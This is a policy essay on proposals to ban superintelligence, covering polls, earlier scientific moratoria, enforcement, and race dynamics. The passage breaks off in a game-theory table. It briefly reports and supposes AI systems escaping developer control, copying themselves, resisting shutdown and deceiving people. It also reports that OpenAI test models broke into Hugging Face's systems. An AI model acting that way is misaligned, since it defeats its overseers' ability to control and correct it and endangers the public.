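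Most surveys about superintelligence itself come from organisations that campaign on AI. An early one is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, ran in the United States. In Britain, ControlAI commissioned the polls in *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) and *2025 Poll Results* (2025), and the research company Public First asked its own question.

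The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of American voters on a sentence very close to the 2025 statement. The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes a poll on the Sanders–Casar bill by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Bryson Gillette polled on the subject again a year after its first survey.

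| Survey | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | US adults | Banning AI that is smarter than humans | 63% support |
| ControlAI, October 2023 | British voters | Whether policy should prevent superintelligent AI | 60% yes |
| Public First, 2024 | UK adults | Whether trying to create superintelligence is a good idea | 21% yes |
| ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% in favour |
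| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | Prohibition until scientific consensus, with strong public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree, 24% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Common Dreams, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI | 68% support, 25% oppose |
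| Mousicos, September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose |

The fall from 64 to 58 per cent between Bryson Gillette's two surveys may not mean that opposition has weakened. The second question was simply about companies building superintelligent AI, and the respondents were registered voters rather than all adults. ControlAI's 73 per cent is also hard to interpret, because someone might object to the speed rather than to superintelligence itself.

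When pollsters asked directly about going ahead, only 21 per cent of respondents in Britain and 16 per cent in Bryson Gillette's first survey were in favour. These figures fall well short of strong buy-in, so the second condition is clearly unmet in both countries. The number of people who would vote for a ban is much less certain.

### How wording changes the answer

In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, voters chose between pairs of policies. One option was to make it illegal to build AI more powerful than any existing system until research proves such AI safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, support for the ban fell by 42 percentage points to 21 per cent, while 66 per cent chose the safety measures.

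Opponents of prohibition could fairly cite this result, but two details of the question weaken it as evidence. The ban would have covered the next ordinary model as well as superintelligence, so it was much broader than the one in the 2025 statement. The alternative was also very attractive. In the wording given in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the required guardrails would stop anyone from making bioweapons with AI and keep the AI itself under human control. People who want a ban doubt that anyone can yet build such guardrails, but a respondent who assumed they would work had little reason to prefer the ban.

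Agree/disagree questions have a different weakness, because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) gives the wording AIMS used to test for this. One statement was "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and another was the same but began "I oppose". In 2023, 71 per cent agreed with the first and 37 per cent with the second. These add up to 108 per cent, so if the same people answered both, at least 8 per cent contradicted themselves. The AIMS question about a ban had the same format, so its 63 per cent is probably somewhat too high.

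The Future of Life Institute's February survey also used this format, presenting the prohibition as one of five principles on human control. Only 45 per cent of respondents strongly agreed with the prohibition, while between 62 and 69 per cent strongly agreed with each of the other four, such as being able to shut powerful systems down promptly. About a quarter weren't sure about the prohibition. These results are some evidence that people weren't simply agreeing with everything, and that support for the ban is less firm than support for human control in general.

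The background information respondents read can also affect measured support. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until 2024, includes three surveys from April 2023 about the six-month pause. Support was 69 per cent among people who had read a message in favour, 58 per cent in a follow-up with modified questions, and 51 per cent among people who had read arguments on both sides. AI Impacts also warns that some sponsors have an agenda and may publish a survey only if they like the results. The published polls would then be an unrepresentative selection even if each one were honest.

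A randomised experiment can prove that wording caused a difference in responses, whereas comparisons between separate surveys cannot, because their samples also differ. In one such experiment, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), researchers asked members of the public to imagine working at a technology company whose largest AI model seemed to have subjective experience. Support for the project was 42 per cent among the 250 people who read nothing about safeguards, 21 per cent among the 258 who read that there were no safeguards, and 48 per cent among the 260 who read that safeguards existed.

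The fall of 21 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the rise of 7 points could be. The scenario isn't about superintelligence, so the numbers don't apply to it directly. But if the effect were similar, a referendum question that promised "strong safeguards" would get a very different level of support from one that didn't mention them. An independent body should write the question, and people should know before they vote whether scientists think the safeguards work.

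Respondents may also guess what a sponsor wants to hear. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey by a group critical of AI companies. If anything, respondents thought the survey was biased in favour of AI. Their written comments were overwhelmingly negative, and the researchers concluded that multiple-choice answers can miss how strongly people feel. This matters because a condition of strong support could mean many supporters, committed supporters or both.

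### Objections to asking the public

Few past technologies had public consent before they spread, as Mowshowitz's reader suggested with examples such as cars and television. In vitro fertilisation is perhaps a better example. Many people found it disturbing before the first birth in 1978, and acceptance grew as they saw healthy children. If doctors had needed strong public support first, those children might never have been born.

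Doctors, however, could try in vitro fertilisation with one willing couple and stop if it went badly. Each household also gave a kind of consent when it bought a car or television, although pedestrians had no such choice about cars. If a superintelligence escaped control, there might be no chance to try again, and people who had never agreed to it would suffer along with its makers. Scientists have asked for broad societal consensus on heritable gene editing, which also affects people who cannot agree to it. The historical objection has some force against an indefinite ban, since people find it hard to support something they cannot observe. Public trials of less capable systems could give them some relevant experience.

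Majorities may also be misinformed. Public First found that 40 per cent of British adults did not know that leading AI laboratories were trying to build superintelligence. In the 2023 AIMS survey, which did not define the term, 24 per cent of Americans thought artificial superintelligence already existed. Bryson Gillette found that better-informed people were less keen on the technology. It tested respondents on 16 questions about what AI could already do. Among the highest scorers, 72 per cent wanted superhuman AI either never or only once proven safe, compared with 49 per cent of the lowest scorers.

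That finding is weaker than it looks. The test asked whether AI could already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and Bryson Gillette counted "yes" as correct. People who already feared AI were probably more likely to say yes, so the score partly measures worry. Self-assessed knowledge also showed the opposite pattern, since people who wanted development to go ahead were unusually likely to call themselves advanced or expert. It is therefore unclear whether learning more about AI would make the average person more or less willing to accept superintelligence. A citizens' assembly would be a good way to find out, since it could record its members' opinions before and after they heard the evidence.

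Requiring scientific consensus as well as public support would keep the ban in place if a misinformed majority wanted a dangerous system. The statement has no similar safeguard for when a misinformed majority rejects a safe and beneficial system, so people would go without the benefits until opinion changed. Supporters of the ban accept this because a mistaken refusal can be reversed later, though the reversal would come too late for people who had died in the meantime of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured.

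Finally, companies could manufacture support. According to Mowshowitz, Daniel Kokotajlo remembers hearing at OpenAI, where he used to work, that "We need to sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and stop the company from building it. This is one person's memory of informal talk, and persuading voters is a normal part of democracy, but it suggests that people inside the company thought public opinion could stop them. A company close to superintelligence would also have unusual means of persuasion. Bryson Gillette's second survey listed persuasion among the things superintelligent AI would do better than humans, and a model could surpass people at persuasion before it surpassed them at everything else.

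Campaigners for a ban also try to influence opinion with celebrities, polls and frightening scenarios. A fair vote would need spending limits for both sides and a prohibition on using AI to persuade individual voters, which would be difficult to enforce. A legally binding promise to share the profits would be a more legitimate way to win people over, because it would address the fear of losing an income.

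Opinion can also change suddenly without manipulation. The Argument, an American magazine, notes that public opinion can shift quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, and a spectacular medical success might have the opposite effect. Requiring two votes at least a year apart, with the same threshold, would make it harder for a publicity campaign or a single dramatic event to decide the matter.

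## Earlier moratoria that were to last until scientists or society agreed

Scientists and governments have halted several lines of research until somebody judged them safe or the public accepted them. The closest precedent for the 2025 statement concerns changes to human genes that children would inherit. The terms scientists set for that work in 2015 required both answers to the safety questions and broad agreement in society. Moratoria on recombinant DNA, dangerous viruses, geoengineering and mirror life had looser conditions, and two of them have ended.

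### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. Around 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was joining the DNA of a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a lecture he gave on the work at a summer school in Sicily that year, after which about eighty people argued about its hazards until midnight. Berg chose not to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria, because the species he would have used has relatives in the human gut.

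In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria a resistance gene that their species did not already have, and the second as linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The halt was to last "until the potential hazards of such recombinant DNA molecules have been better evaluated", or until there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Meeting either condition would end the halt, whereas the 2025 statement requires both of its conditions to be met.

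About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. Most were molecular biologists, though lawyers, physicians and journalists also came. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that every experiment should include containment matched as closely as possible to its estimated risk. They defined four levels of physical containment, which *CRISPR as agent* describes as the meeting's most significant result. They also kept a few experiments off limits.

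The moratorium therefore ended after seven months, although nobody had yet established how dangerous the molecules were. No one is known to have broken it. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar scheme into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed them from 1978 as no harm appeared. Some of the scientists who had called for the halt, including James Watson, later regretted it. But the short delay to a few experiments did little harm, and American regulators approved human insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982.

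The public had almost no say at Asilomar. In 1976 Harvard's plans for a new laboratory alarmed the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which stopped the riskier experiments in the city and appointed a panel of residents to hear the evidence. The panel recommended allowing the work with extra precautions, which the council wrote into law in February 1977. The vote covered only one city's laboratories, but it is the best evidence from this period that ordinary people can judge a technical question in a few months.

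### The two conditions for editing inherited genes

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos and then starting a pregnancy, so that the child's descendants may inherit the change. It became a realistic possibility after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies hosted a summit in Washington. The organising committee, which included Berg, published its conclusions in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015).

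The committee wrote that any clinical use would be irresponsible "unless and until" two conditions were met: "the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved", and there is "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". It also wanted regulators to oversee any use. The 2025 statement is clearly similar, but the committee was more careful in several ways.

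The 2015 International Summit on Human Gene Editing statement required broad agreement on each "proposed application", so a society could accept editing to prevent a fatal disease and reject editing for height. It also required weighing risks against benefits and alternatives, whereas the 2025 superintelligence statement requires scientific consensus only on safety and control. The 2015 statement recommended revisiting the question "on a regular basis".

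The greatest practical difference from a ban on superintelligence is that scientists could study almost everything about the technique without doing what the committee opposed. The committee wanted intensive laboratory work to continue, including the editing of human embryos, provided nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy. Dean Ball's complaint that a ban would prevent the research needed to lift it applies much less to embryo editing, because implanting an embryo is a separate and unmistakable act, whereas a developer who trains a superintelligent system has already built it.

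Neither the 2015 committee nor the 2025 statement specified who would decide whether its conditions had been met. The committee asked the academies to create a permanent international forum that would include patients, people with disabilities and faith leaders as well as scientists. The academies' presidents welcomed the idea in the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015). The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* called the summit's conclusion "inconclusive" and objected to treating the choice as mainly scientific. Both criticisms would also apply to a scientific panel that tried to certify public support for superintelligence.

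### The births of 2018 and the argument over a moratorium

On 26 November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Shenzhen researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes his team had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned the work for its weak medical justification, poor design and secrecy. A third edited child was born the next year, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none had made them public.

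The scientists' declaration carried no penalty and did not stop He Jiankui. China later added a ban on implanting edited embryos to its criminal code. The BioEdge report *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* interprets the ban as a retrospective justification for jailing him.

The Hong Kong organisers also changed the conditions for clinical use. They still considered it irresponsible, but thought it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials. Their criteria included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects", but not broad societal consensus. They predicted that public acceptability would vary between jurisdictions and lead to different policies. Five of the organisers, including the chair, David Baltimore, had also served on the 2015 committee.

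The condition of public agreement lasted three years. Then a new committee wrote a different list, and nobody announced that society had agreed or that its agreement no longer mattered. The same could happen to the 2025 statement's conditions if they stay in a declaration, whereas a legislature would have to vote to drop a condition written into statute.

Four other members of the 2015 committee, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker and Berg, instead joined 14 colleagues in calling for a global moratorium in *Nature* in March 2019. Under their proposal, countries would allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed its plan internationally for perhaps two years and determined that its own people broadly agreed. The proposal therefore specified that each national government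 would decide, and when it could first do so.

Jennifer Doudna, who helped invent CRISPR editing and sat on both summit committees, did not sign. She preferred strict regulation to a moratorium, which she thought would have no definite end and no path to responsible use. The first period was fixed, which partly meets her objection, but the later requirement of societal consensus could have kept a country waiting indefinitely. Governments did not adopt the plan.

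### Genome editing from 2023 to 2026

At a third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", because neither the safety standards nor the rules for governing it were ready. In May 2025 three organisations of cell and gene therapy specialists called for a ten-year moratorium. It is easier to check whether ten years have passed than whether a consensus exists, but ten years might be too short or too long.

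Meanwhile, the technique has improved. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, on embryos not meant for pregnancies. The biochemist Alexis Komor told Scientific American ("Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses") that "the cat's out of the bag", and other scientists feared that the United States was becoming more accepting of enhancement. The University of Cambridge, whose researchers also used base editing on embryos, still says that clinical use would need extensive safety testing and "broad public debate and support".

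One obstacle to proving that heritable genome editing is safe may never go away. In Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), two geneticists explain that doctors can test only a sample of an embryo's cells, because testing all of them would destroy it. If the untested cells were not edited and grew into the liver, an edit meant to prevent liver disease might fail. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they use low-stakes tests to predict what a system would do with real power.

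Governments have mostly made the restriction firmer. Japan used to rely on guidelines without penalties, but an expert panel concluded that only a law would make them effective, according to JST, a Japanese science agency. On 17 July 2026 parliament banned the implantation of edited embryos, with a penalty of up to ten years in prison, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. The Washington Post's *DNA editing of human embryos reignites debate over designer babies* describes reproductive use as effectively banned in the United States too. A budget clause that Congress must renew every year forbids the drug regulator to consider applications.

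The question of consent can reopen, as it did in South Africa. The country's research ethics council issued guidelines in 2024 with a section on heritable editing, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates asked for wider consultation. A national dialogue in October 2026 reached no decision, but one of its main conclusions was that ethical questions would remain even if the practice were safe. The legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argued there that reproductive freedom should cover heritable editing, so that the state would have to justify restricting it. That would reverse the burden of proof the 2015 committee had chosen.

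Bioethicists also disagree. Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international rules before anyone moves towards clinical use, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026) reports that Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan think the case for prohibition weakens if later generations could undo an edit. Their argument is reasonable for genes but would be hard to extend to a superintelligence that had escaped control.

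Eleven years after the first international summit on human gene editing, no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing, and nobody has confirmed the birth of another gene-edited child since the three from He Jiankui's experiment.

### Viruses that researchers make more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the controversial kind makes viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days while governments and the public discussed them. They extended the halt to a year, then ended it in countries that had decided on rules for the research.

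In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause was to last until officials had completed a broad review and adopted a new policy. It affected about 20 projects, and NIH exempted roughly half of them. Privately funded work and work abroad could continue.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after just over three years, when its parent department introduced a special review for such projects. The government had promised only a procedure, and scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the risk. In 2019 *Science* revealed that the reviewers had approved two bird flu projects without a public announcement, which did little to build public trust.

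In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension, to last until officials had written a replacement policy. The White House missed its own 120-day deadline for that policy.

### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, though not the United States, adopted a decision against it. The Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces the text, which would allow no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity "until there is an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and countries have given "appropriate consideration" to the environmental, social and cultural risks. Small, controlled experiments could go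 ahead if they were assessed first.

The decision only "invites" governments to consider this as guidance, and it doesn't specify who should judge whether the scientific basis is adequate. Officials twice asked the members what they had done about it, and five countries replied: Estonia, Britain, France, Canada and Bolivia. In a later decision, quoted in InforMEA's *Climate related geoengineering*, the members acknowledged that existing law was "an incomplete basis for global regulation".

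They also adopted the halt before they had a precise definition. A footnote applies it to any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight or stores more carbon on a large scale and may affect biodiversity, "until a more precise definition can be developed". Max Tegmark's view that people can agree on a ban first and define it later therefore has a precedent. But the loose definition makes the halt harder to enforce, because anyone accused of a breach can dispute whether a project is large enough to count.

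Compliance has been uneven. In 2012 a company dumped about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off Canada to feed plankton. ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), written by campaigners against geoengineering, alleges that several member countries sponsor or allow projects that may violate the decision. Members still reaffirmed the decision by consensus in 2024 and urged one another to implement it. Interest in geoengineering is growing, and Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders this autumn.

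Public objections have sometimes stopped work that the decision would allow. In 2021 Harvard researchers cancelled a balloon flight in Sweden after protests from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, even though the flight would only have tested equipment. Critics of the 2025 statement could fairly cite this as a case where opponents demanded consent for harmless preparation as well as for the dangerous activity itself.

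### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that kill bacteria probably could not infect it. If it escaped, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

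In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that scientists around the world have since taken up the issue. John Glass, a synthetic biologist quoted in Tom Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), considers it something "pretty much everyone agrees" on.

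Of all the cases, mirror life poses the danger most like the one people fear from superintelligence, since the organism does not exist and there might be no chance to recover from the first mistake. The two also share a problem with precursors. Mirror molecules could make useful, long-lasting medicines, but the equipment for making them in quantity could bring a mirror cell closer, so scientists disagree about where to stop. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some want to ban or heavily restrict the research.

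Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to build a mirror organism in 10 to 30 years. Since no one could break the moratorium yet, the fact that nobody has built one is weak evidence of restraint.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Condition for resuming | Who judged | Length | Obeyed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | Scientists at Asilomar | 7 months | No known breach | Containment rules |
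| Geoengineering, 2010 | Adequate scientific basis and consideration of the risks | Nobody named | At least 14 years | Disputed | Reaffirmed in 2024 |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | Time for discussion, at first 60 days | The researchers | 1 year | No known breach | Resumed where rules were ready |
| US virus funding, 2014 | A completed review and a new policy | US government | 3 years 2 months | Yes, with many exemptions | Special review of projects |
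| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Safety resolved and broad societal consensus | Nobody named | 11 years so far | One known offender, three children | Still in force, often as law |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Compelling evidence against extraordinary danger | Nobody named | 2 years so far | Untested | Still in force |

The moratoria that ended did so when somebody finished a task, such as writing containment rules or a funding policy. Those that depend on a judgement about the state of the science or of society that nobody was appointed to make have not ended. This pattern suggests that the 2025 statement's conditions, as worded, would keep a ban in place for a very long time unless somebody rewrote them. However, six cases are too few to prove a rule, and the moratoria that have not ended may involve harder problems. Supporters who think superintelligence is decades from being safe may see a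 long ban as an advantage.

### How closely superintelligence resembles these cases

The scientists who asked for the halt in 1974 were the ones who would have done the experiments. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had invented the main method of cloning genes, signed Berg's letter. The mirror-life scientists likewise gave up their own work. Hinton and Bengio have great authority in AI, but they do not decide what OpenAI or Google trains next, and hardly any heads of frontier companies signed the 2025 statement. A voluntary halt is therefore much less likely to hold in AI than it was in molecular biology, where a single determined outsider was still able to break the consensus on embryos.

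A prohibition on superintelligence would have fewer actors to monitor than a moratorium on implanting edited embryos. Many fertility clinics could in principle implant an edited embryo, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Their data centres are also easier to detect than a pregnancy like the one He Jiankui kept secret for months. These advantages would shrink as better algorithms reduced the computing needed, and research on algorithms is no easier to detect than research on embryos.

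Military interest in AI weakens the comparison with earlier scientists' moratoria. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly building a programme to engineer germs as weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised Asilomar, whereas states organised the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later. The Soviet Union violated that treaty. AI is already useful to armies, whereas edited babies and mirror bacteria are of little use to them, so weapons treaties are a better guide to the military side of the problem than any scientists' moratorium.

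### Whether restraint worked only because it was cheap

People who think the earlier moratoria support a ban can point to genome editing. Only one researcher is known to have broken the rule in eleven years, even though the technique is inexpensive and some parents would pay a great deal for a taller or cleverer child. Other scientists condemned him, and his government imprisoned him. The norm also held after new technology made editing more accurate.

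Sceptics reply that hardly anyone needed what these moratoria forbade. Couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. If both parents carry cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one in four chance of having the disease, so all five embryos in a batch would have it only about one time in a thousand. Scientists cannot yet edit embryos for intelligence because they do not know which combination of genes to change. Geoengineering has few potential customers other than governments, and chemists can make mirror molecules without a living mirror cell.

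Recombinant DNA is the main exception because, as *Trust in Science* observes, its commercial promise was clear from the start. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, which eventually earned about $255 million. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The moratorium still held, but it lasted only seven months and covered only a few experiments. During the race to clone the insulin gene, a University of California team used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified and later destroyed the results. Many biologists lobbied against turning NIH's guidelines into law, and Congress never did.

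The sceptics are right that none of these cases shows a long halt surviving strong commercial pressure. But they also treat the lack of money as separate from the halt, which is less convincing. Investors had good reason to avoid embryo editing while it could lead to prison, so the rule helped to keep the industry small. This deterrent may be weakening. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a start-up researching heritable editing, had raised $30 million from investors including Sam Altman. The company said it would not try to create a child until it had shown the technique to be safe.

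Timing may therefore matter as much as commercial value. The mirror-life scientists issued their warning perhaps decades before anyone could build the organism, and the 2015 committee wrote its conditions before there was a business in edited embryos. By October 2025, several of the world's richest companies had already announced that they were building superintelligence, so a ban would have to stop an existing industry.

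## Rival states, concentrated power and the cost of delay

Stopping an industry of that size would take force, and Dean Ball's main objection to the 2025 statement is about who would use it. Others object that a country that stops may fall behind one that continues, or that people will die waiting for cures a superintelligence could have found.

### Who would enforce the ban

Ball was a White House adviser on AI earlier in 2025. His argument runs roughly as follows:

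1. Nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it.
2. A ban that could ever end therefore needs a place where somebody may build it legally.
3. Only governments acting together, with force behind them, could stop everyone else.
4. Those governments would then control superintelligence as well as the world's armies and police.
5. The ban would therefore concentrate power more dangerously than today's competition between companies does.

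Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes Ball as saying that such a "sanctioned venue" would be "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". He does not consider a race between a few private laboratories ideal, but he thinks a government monopoly would be worse. Sriram Krishnan endorsed Ball's argument.

Mowshowitz records several replies. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a ban would have to take the form Ball described, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Siméon Campos pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and thought a ban could be equally safe with much less centralisation. Mowshowitz complains that Ball and Krishnan recognise only two options, building superintelligence as soon as possible or giving a world body unchecked power. He thinks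 there are others, and that people can oppose the first without endorsing the second.

Campos's point works best for technologies whose dangers stay mostly in the country that allows them. A superintelligence built anywhere could harm people everywhere, so somebody would have to check every country capable of building one. But the inspectors would not have to build one themselves. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects factories around the world without an army or chemical weapons of its own, and leaves governments to act on what it finds. Ball's problem would become serious when the conditions for lifting the ban were met and somebody had to build the first approved system. The statement does not specify who that would be. Licensing several companies in different countries would spread the power, but it would also create more chances for an accident.

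Power could become just as concentrated without a ban. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the first countries to build superintelligence would stop others from following, by force if necessary, much as the first nuclear powers tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. This somewhat weakens Ball's argument, because an uncontrolled race could also end in a monopoly if superintelligence gives its owner overwhelming power, and if it does not, there is less reason to fear an official builder. He could answer that several companies might reach superintelligence at about the same time and keep one another in check, but a company whose AI was improving itself quickly might soon pull ahead.

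Enforcing a ban is also dangerous. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a strict worldwide ban could become permanent because no one could continue the work elsewhere, and that the enforcement system might eventually lead to totalitarian rule. Looser enforcement would leave development to secret programmes and the least cooperative states. Exempting the armed forces would be a particularly bad compromise because it would move the work to the people with the most interest in destructive uses and the least public oversight. The British bill at least avoids this by applying the ban to the government too.

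### The debate between Tegmark and Ball

Ball and Max Tegmark argued about these dangers in the *Doom Debates* episode that The Cognitive Revolution republished. Ball said that losing to China would be bad, but he was more afraid of a society in which a small group controls AI, a protected middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little power over their own lives. He thought a licensing system would make this more likely, because established professions and businesses would use the regulator to block competition from AI.

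Tegmark argued for regulating AI through ordinary safety rules, which do not require a world government. He noted that he is not allowed to start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory, even if he promises to be careful. Society learned to make cars safer after people had died in them, but he thinks learning from mistakes stops working once a technology is so powerful that one mistake is too many. He puts hydrogen bombs and superintelligence in that category, but not AI tools for medicine or driving.

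Ball would rely more on liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. He conceded that this works badly for extreme risks. If a company's model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt the company and still recover only a small fraction of their losses. For such cases he favours controls at physical choke points, such as requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. These controls are a good defence against a terrorist using a chatbot, but they offer much less protection against a system that escapes its developer's control, because such a system might not need to order anything from a laboratory.

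They also disagreed about recursive self-improvement. Ball said that people have always used general-purpose technologies to improve those same technologies, without the process running out of control. For example, iron tools helped to make better iron, and engineers design computers on computers. Tegmark replied that people had always been part of the process and had limited its speed, whereas research done entirely by AI could proceed more like a nuclear chain reaction.

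Tegmark estimated that, without regulation, the chance of losing control of superintelligence was above 90 per cent. Ball, whose own estimate was far below 1 per cent, suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. In summer 2026, however, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. This weakens Ball's reassurance, because a company's judgement about what to release does not help if a system gets out before release.

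The host, Liron Shapira, concluded that this difference in probabilities explained the whole disagreement, and that two people who both put the risk at 25 per cent would propose similar policies. They would probably agree on whether to regulate before harm occurs. But they might still disagree about who should hold the power, since someone could fear both an uncontrolled superintelligence and the authority set up to prevent it.

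### Why a country might race

The argument from rivalry can be put in four steps:

1. The first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over the others.
2. A country that stops while its rival continues will probably lose that advantage.
3. No country can be sure that its rivals have stopped.
4. Each country should therefore keep building, even if all of them would be safer stopping together.

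James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued soon after the 2025 statement that an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He cited Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan for reaching superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

President Trump takes a similar view. On 22 September 2026 he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call. But he had announced that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. He may have meant leadership in AI generally, which a country could pursue without building anything the 2025 statement would ban.

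Des Browne, the former British defence secretary, rejects the first step. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and would deprive every state of its sovereignty. He writes that a nuclear weapon remains a tool of whoever holds it, but a superintelligence could copy itself, improve itself and resist being shut down. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI also calls for a ban. The day after Trump's remarks, Miotti (2026) urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

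### When racing is the best choice

Trump and Browne could both be reasoning correctly from different beliefs about what the winner would get. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to calculate how bad a loss of control must be before a country does better by pausing. Two of them, including Anthony Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the results using their published formulas.

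In one model, each of two countries either races or pauses. A country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A country that pauses avoids this risk but develops AI more slowly. If two equally capable countries make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins about 82 per cent of the time under one of the model's settings for how uncertain the technology is.

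The table uses their formulas to show one country's average score under three views of how bad a loss of control would be for both countries. Winning safely is worth 100 points, and losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 0.

| This country | Its rival | Loss of control scores 0 | Loss of control scores −500 | Loss of control scores −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
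| Races | Pauses | 69.5 | 8.2 | −53.1 |
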